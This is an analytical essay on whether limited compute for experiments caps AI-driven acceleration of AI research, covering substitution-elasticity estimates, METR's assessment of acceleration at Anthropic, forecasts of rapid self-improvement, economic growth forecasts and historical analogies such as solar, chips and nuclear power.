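Here K is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or AI. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the L term shrinks toward zero and output approaches a cap of 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 2 when ρ is −1 and 32 when ρ is −0.2. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no cap.

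| ρ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No cap |
| 0.61 | 4.6 | 35 | No cap |

With ten times the labour, the rows for −0.2 and 0 are almost the same, although only the row for −0.2 has a cap. A company could therefore speed up its research considerably without learning whether a bottleneck is ahead. A bottleneck may also still allow a dramatic change. With a cap of 32, a company could eventually do 32 years' worth of research in a year, although each new idea would be harder to find than the last.

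The most direct attempt to measure ρ, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), produced two incompatible estimates. It studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that companies can easily substitute computing power for researchers, and gives one of the two estimates, a ρ of about 0.61.

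But leading AI models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-full-scale experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, they found that labour and experiments were almost perfect complements (ρ falls towards minus infinity), so extra labour adds almost nothing without extra experiments.

Their data, 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, can't show which answer is right. For every company and year, they assumed that research used a third as much computing power as training, a ratio based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

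Many forecasts avoid the problem by setting ρ to zero, which turns the formula into a simple product of powers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour an exponent of 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of American spending on research and development. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses 0.55. Multiplying labour by ten would raise research effort 5-fold with the first exponent and 3.5-fold with the second. The exponent affects the speed, but no exponent can produce a cap, so setting ρ to zero means assuming an answer to the question that Whitfill and Wu tried to settle.

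People can be a bottleneck too. If AI did 80% of the research tasks instantly and people spent all their time on the remaining 20%, they would get through five times as much. If AI did 95%, they would get through 20 times as much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a model of this kind to distinguish more efficient AI, which does more of the tasks it can already do, from more capable AI, which reduces the share that only people can do. Once people are the bottleneck, only greater capability helps much. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which is another possible bottleneck.

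Cunningham and colleagues list other inputs, including data and the computing power needed to train models and to run AI researchers. Chips that run AI researchers aren't available for experiments, so a company can't add unlimited AI labour while its supply of everything else stays fixed. The heaviest users among researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

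### How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR report that AI time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete, are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. That is about tenfold growth a year. The average since 2019 was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year.

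Progress on tasks that need judgement has been less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI on tasks with answers that software can check, such as coding and mathematics, but the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear. Coding ability could therefore keep improving while research judgement stalls, just as transistor counts kept rising after clock speeds levelled off, though the two had risen together for thirty years.

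METR also investigated whether AI progress has sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Compared with the earlier rate |
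|---|---|
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth in Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which implies that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. But AI still could not contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of model training.

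Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses METR's conclusion that no bottleneck it saw would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. That analysis is what a reader would most need to estimate ρ.

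The acceleration surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. The AI Futures Project, which in August had put progress at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's estimate puts AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace a company's entire research staff, if nobody deliberately slows development.

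That is a large change to make on the basis of one report, and early impressions of a forecast can be wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors model had underestimated algorithmic progress, forecast that AI's 50% time horizon would reach a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. By March, when a new model reached about 12 hours, she judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But in November Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to her original median. The comparison is imperfect because METR had added harder tasks to its test.

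### What the speed-up implies about bottlenecks

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

- Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. Training compute did not speed up, so software must have improved two to three times as fast as before.
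- Software progress needs labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the computing power for experiments didn't speed up, labour must have increased by the square of that figure, or 4- to 9-fold.
- Researchers who make discoveries faster also use up the easy ones sooner, so they need still more labour to keep up the pace. This brings the estimate to about 10-fold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to the calculated figure, but the calculation sets ρ to zero. If ρ were −1, more labour without more experiments could not have more than doubled research effort, so a two- to threefold speed-up in software would be nearly impossible. METR's finding would therefore be good evidence against a severe bottleneck, provided that experiments got no more computing power than usual.

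The researchers may well have got more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone raises software progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and computing power raises it by 100%. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, but the computing power used for experiments is a separate quantity.

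Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better models seem to add much more research labour than he had expected, and extra research effort seems to produce slightly more progress than he had thought. He changed his view only a little on the middle stage, which is whether extra labour can raise total research effort when computing power is limited. He thinks the evidence counts against the view that labour barely helps, but doesn't test his preferred view that computing power eventually caps progress at several times today's pace. The formula supports his caution, because a tenfold increase in labour has almost the same effect whether ρ is −0.2 or 0.

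AI agents still need help with many tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), estimates how often agents finish tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

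If a project were split equally between those two kinds of work, AI would finish 52% of it. People would have to do the other 48%, so they could complete at most about twice as many projects, even if checking the AI's work took no time. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from rising as fast as its measures of coding and experiments.

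### Would faster AI research transform the economy?

An AI company can speed up its own research without changing how quickly hospitals, factories or governments work. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public what AI would do to the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected growth of about 2.5% a year, above the usual official and private forecasts of 1.7 to 2%.

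Respondents also made forecasts for a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and some research that used to take years takes months or days. In that scenario, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. At that rate the economy doubles every 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%.

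Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do, rather than how soon it would arrive. So if the AI forecasting tournaments show AI passing every benchmark ahead of schedule, the people who expected slow progress will have been wrong, but most of the disagreement about growth will remain.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for gradual change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and work around them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the changes organisations must make to use them. They expect organisations to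 change most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

Their critics reply that people have taken up AI faster than earlier technologies. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader pointed out that using a chatbot is very different from putting an AI agent in charge of a process. That reader still had to sign some documents in pen and fax them, four decades after the people involved had started using email. Another reader noted that the claim that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, cited as evidence of AI's popularity, came from a survey of doctors who already used such models.

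The economist Charles Jones's weak-link models explain why even excellent AI might have a limited effect. The arithmetic is the same as for research. Suppose AI makes tasks worth 30% of the economy free and instant, while people do the rest at the old speed. If ρ is −1, output rises by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). If AI does this for 90% of the economy, output rises tenfold (1 ÷ 0.1). So growth may look ordinary while AI automates the first half of the economy's tasks, then speed up sharply when few tasks are left to automate.

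Software development already shows some of this pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, which is consistent with that warning.

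The forecasting record is a reason to be especially sceptical of predictions about the economy. Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Hinton were all better at predicting what technology could do than at predicting its wider effects. AI revenue is an exception, since it grew faster than most forecasters expected. But the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic reached by July is only about 0.3% of US GDP, which is too little to show yet whether AI will change the economy's growth rate.

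### Which past cases does AI research resemble?

People who expect a fast takeoff can point to solar panels and computer chips, which kept improving for decades because engineers found ways around one limit after another. Energy modellers who assumed solar costs would not fall below a certain level, and chip experts who expected optical printing to stop improving, underestimated this kind of adaptation. AI researchers can likewise make up for scarce computing power by running smaller experiments or choosing them more carefully.

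AI companies also don't have to wait for customers to adopt their research tools. Medical licensing rules and malpractice insurance slow the use of AI in radiology, but no comparable rules stop a company from letting AI write its training code. The closest earlier case is SpaceX, which was its own customer for about half of its Falcon 9 launches and expanded much faster than Brooks had foreseen. So although adoption delays explain many failed technology forecasts, they are a weak argument against rapid progress inside AI companies.

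People who expect a slower takeoff can point to the many fields in which researchers had to work harder for each new improvement. They can also cite processor clock speeds, which stopped rising because chips ran too hot, and nuclear power, where cheap fuel mattered little because the plants were expensive to build. A shortage of computing power for experiments would resemble the nuclear case.

Shortages often end when high prices attract new suppliers, as happened with polysilicon for solar panels. That took several years, and a fast takeoff would allow much less time. In late 2025, the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was that the capacity of the largest data centres would grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or about 17% a year. Better chips will increase computing power further, and forecasters have underestimated AI before.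 Still, if research labour grew tenfold in a year or two, it would far outpace the construction of data centres, so a bottleneck could matter a great deal in a fast takeoff even if it would matter little over twenty years.

The shortage of computing power seems the strongest historical argument against an extremely fast takeoff. For the wider economy, the best comparisons are driverless cars and radiology, where the technology improved but rare situations, rules and the job's other tasks slowed adoption. One could reasonably expect AI research to accelerate sharply and the economy to respond much more slowly.

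In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that believers in imminent superintelligence have forecast AI's abilities better than many of their critics. But he doubts that AI will soon automate its own development, surpass people at almost everything and transform the world shortly afterwards. One of his reasons is that extraordinary events are rare, and this would be the largest and fastest transformation in human history.

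What the record implies depends on which forecasts are used for comparison. Very few predictions that the world is about to be transformed have come true. But when AI's abilities have surprised forecasters since 2022, it has mostly been by improving faster than expected, and the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal were badly wrong. A low starting probability is reasonable for an economic transformation within a few years, but less so for continued acceleration in AI research, since METR has already observed acceleration at one company.

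Williams doesn't consider any of the sceptical arguments decisive. He thinks they show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and its effects more gradual than believers expect. He therefore wants public decisions to allow for the possibility that the believers are right. The record gives some support to this view. Driverless taxis and speech recognition both arrived, though the taxis came several years after the promised dates and speech recognition about a decade later than Kurzweil predicted.

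Measurement could settle more of the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With those figures, researchers could compare research effort with the labour and computing power used to produce it. Suppose computing power for experiments stayed fixed while labour grew to 10 times its original level. Research effort would rise to 2.8 times its original level if ρ, which measures how easily labour can substitute for computing power, is −0.2, and to 3.2 times if ρ is 0. If labour grew to 100 times its original level, research effort would rise to 6 times and 10 times, respectively.
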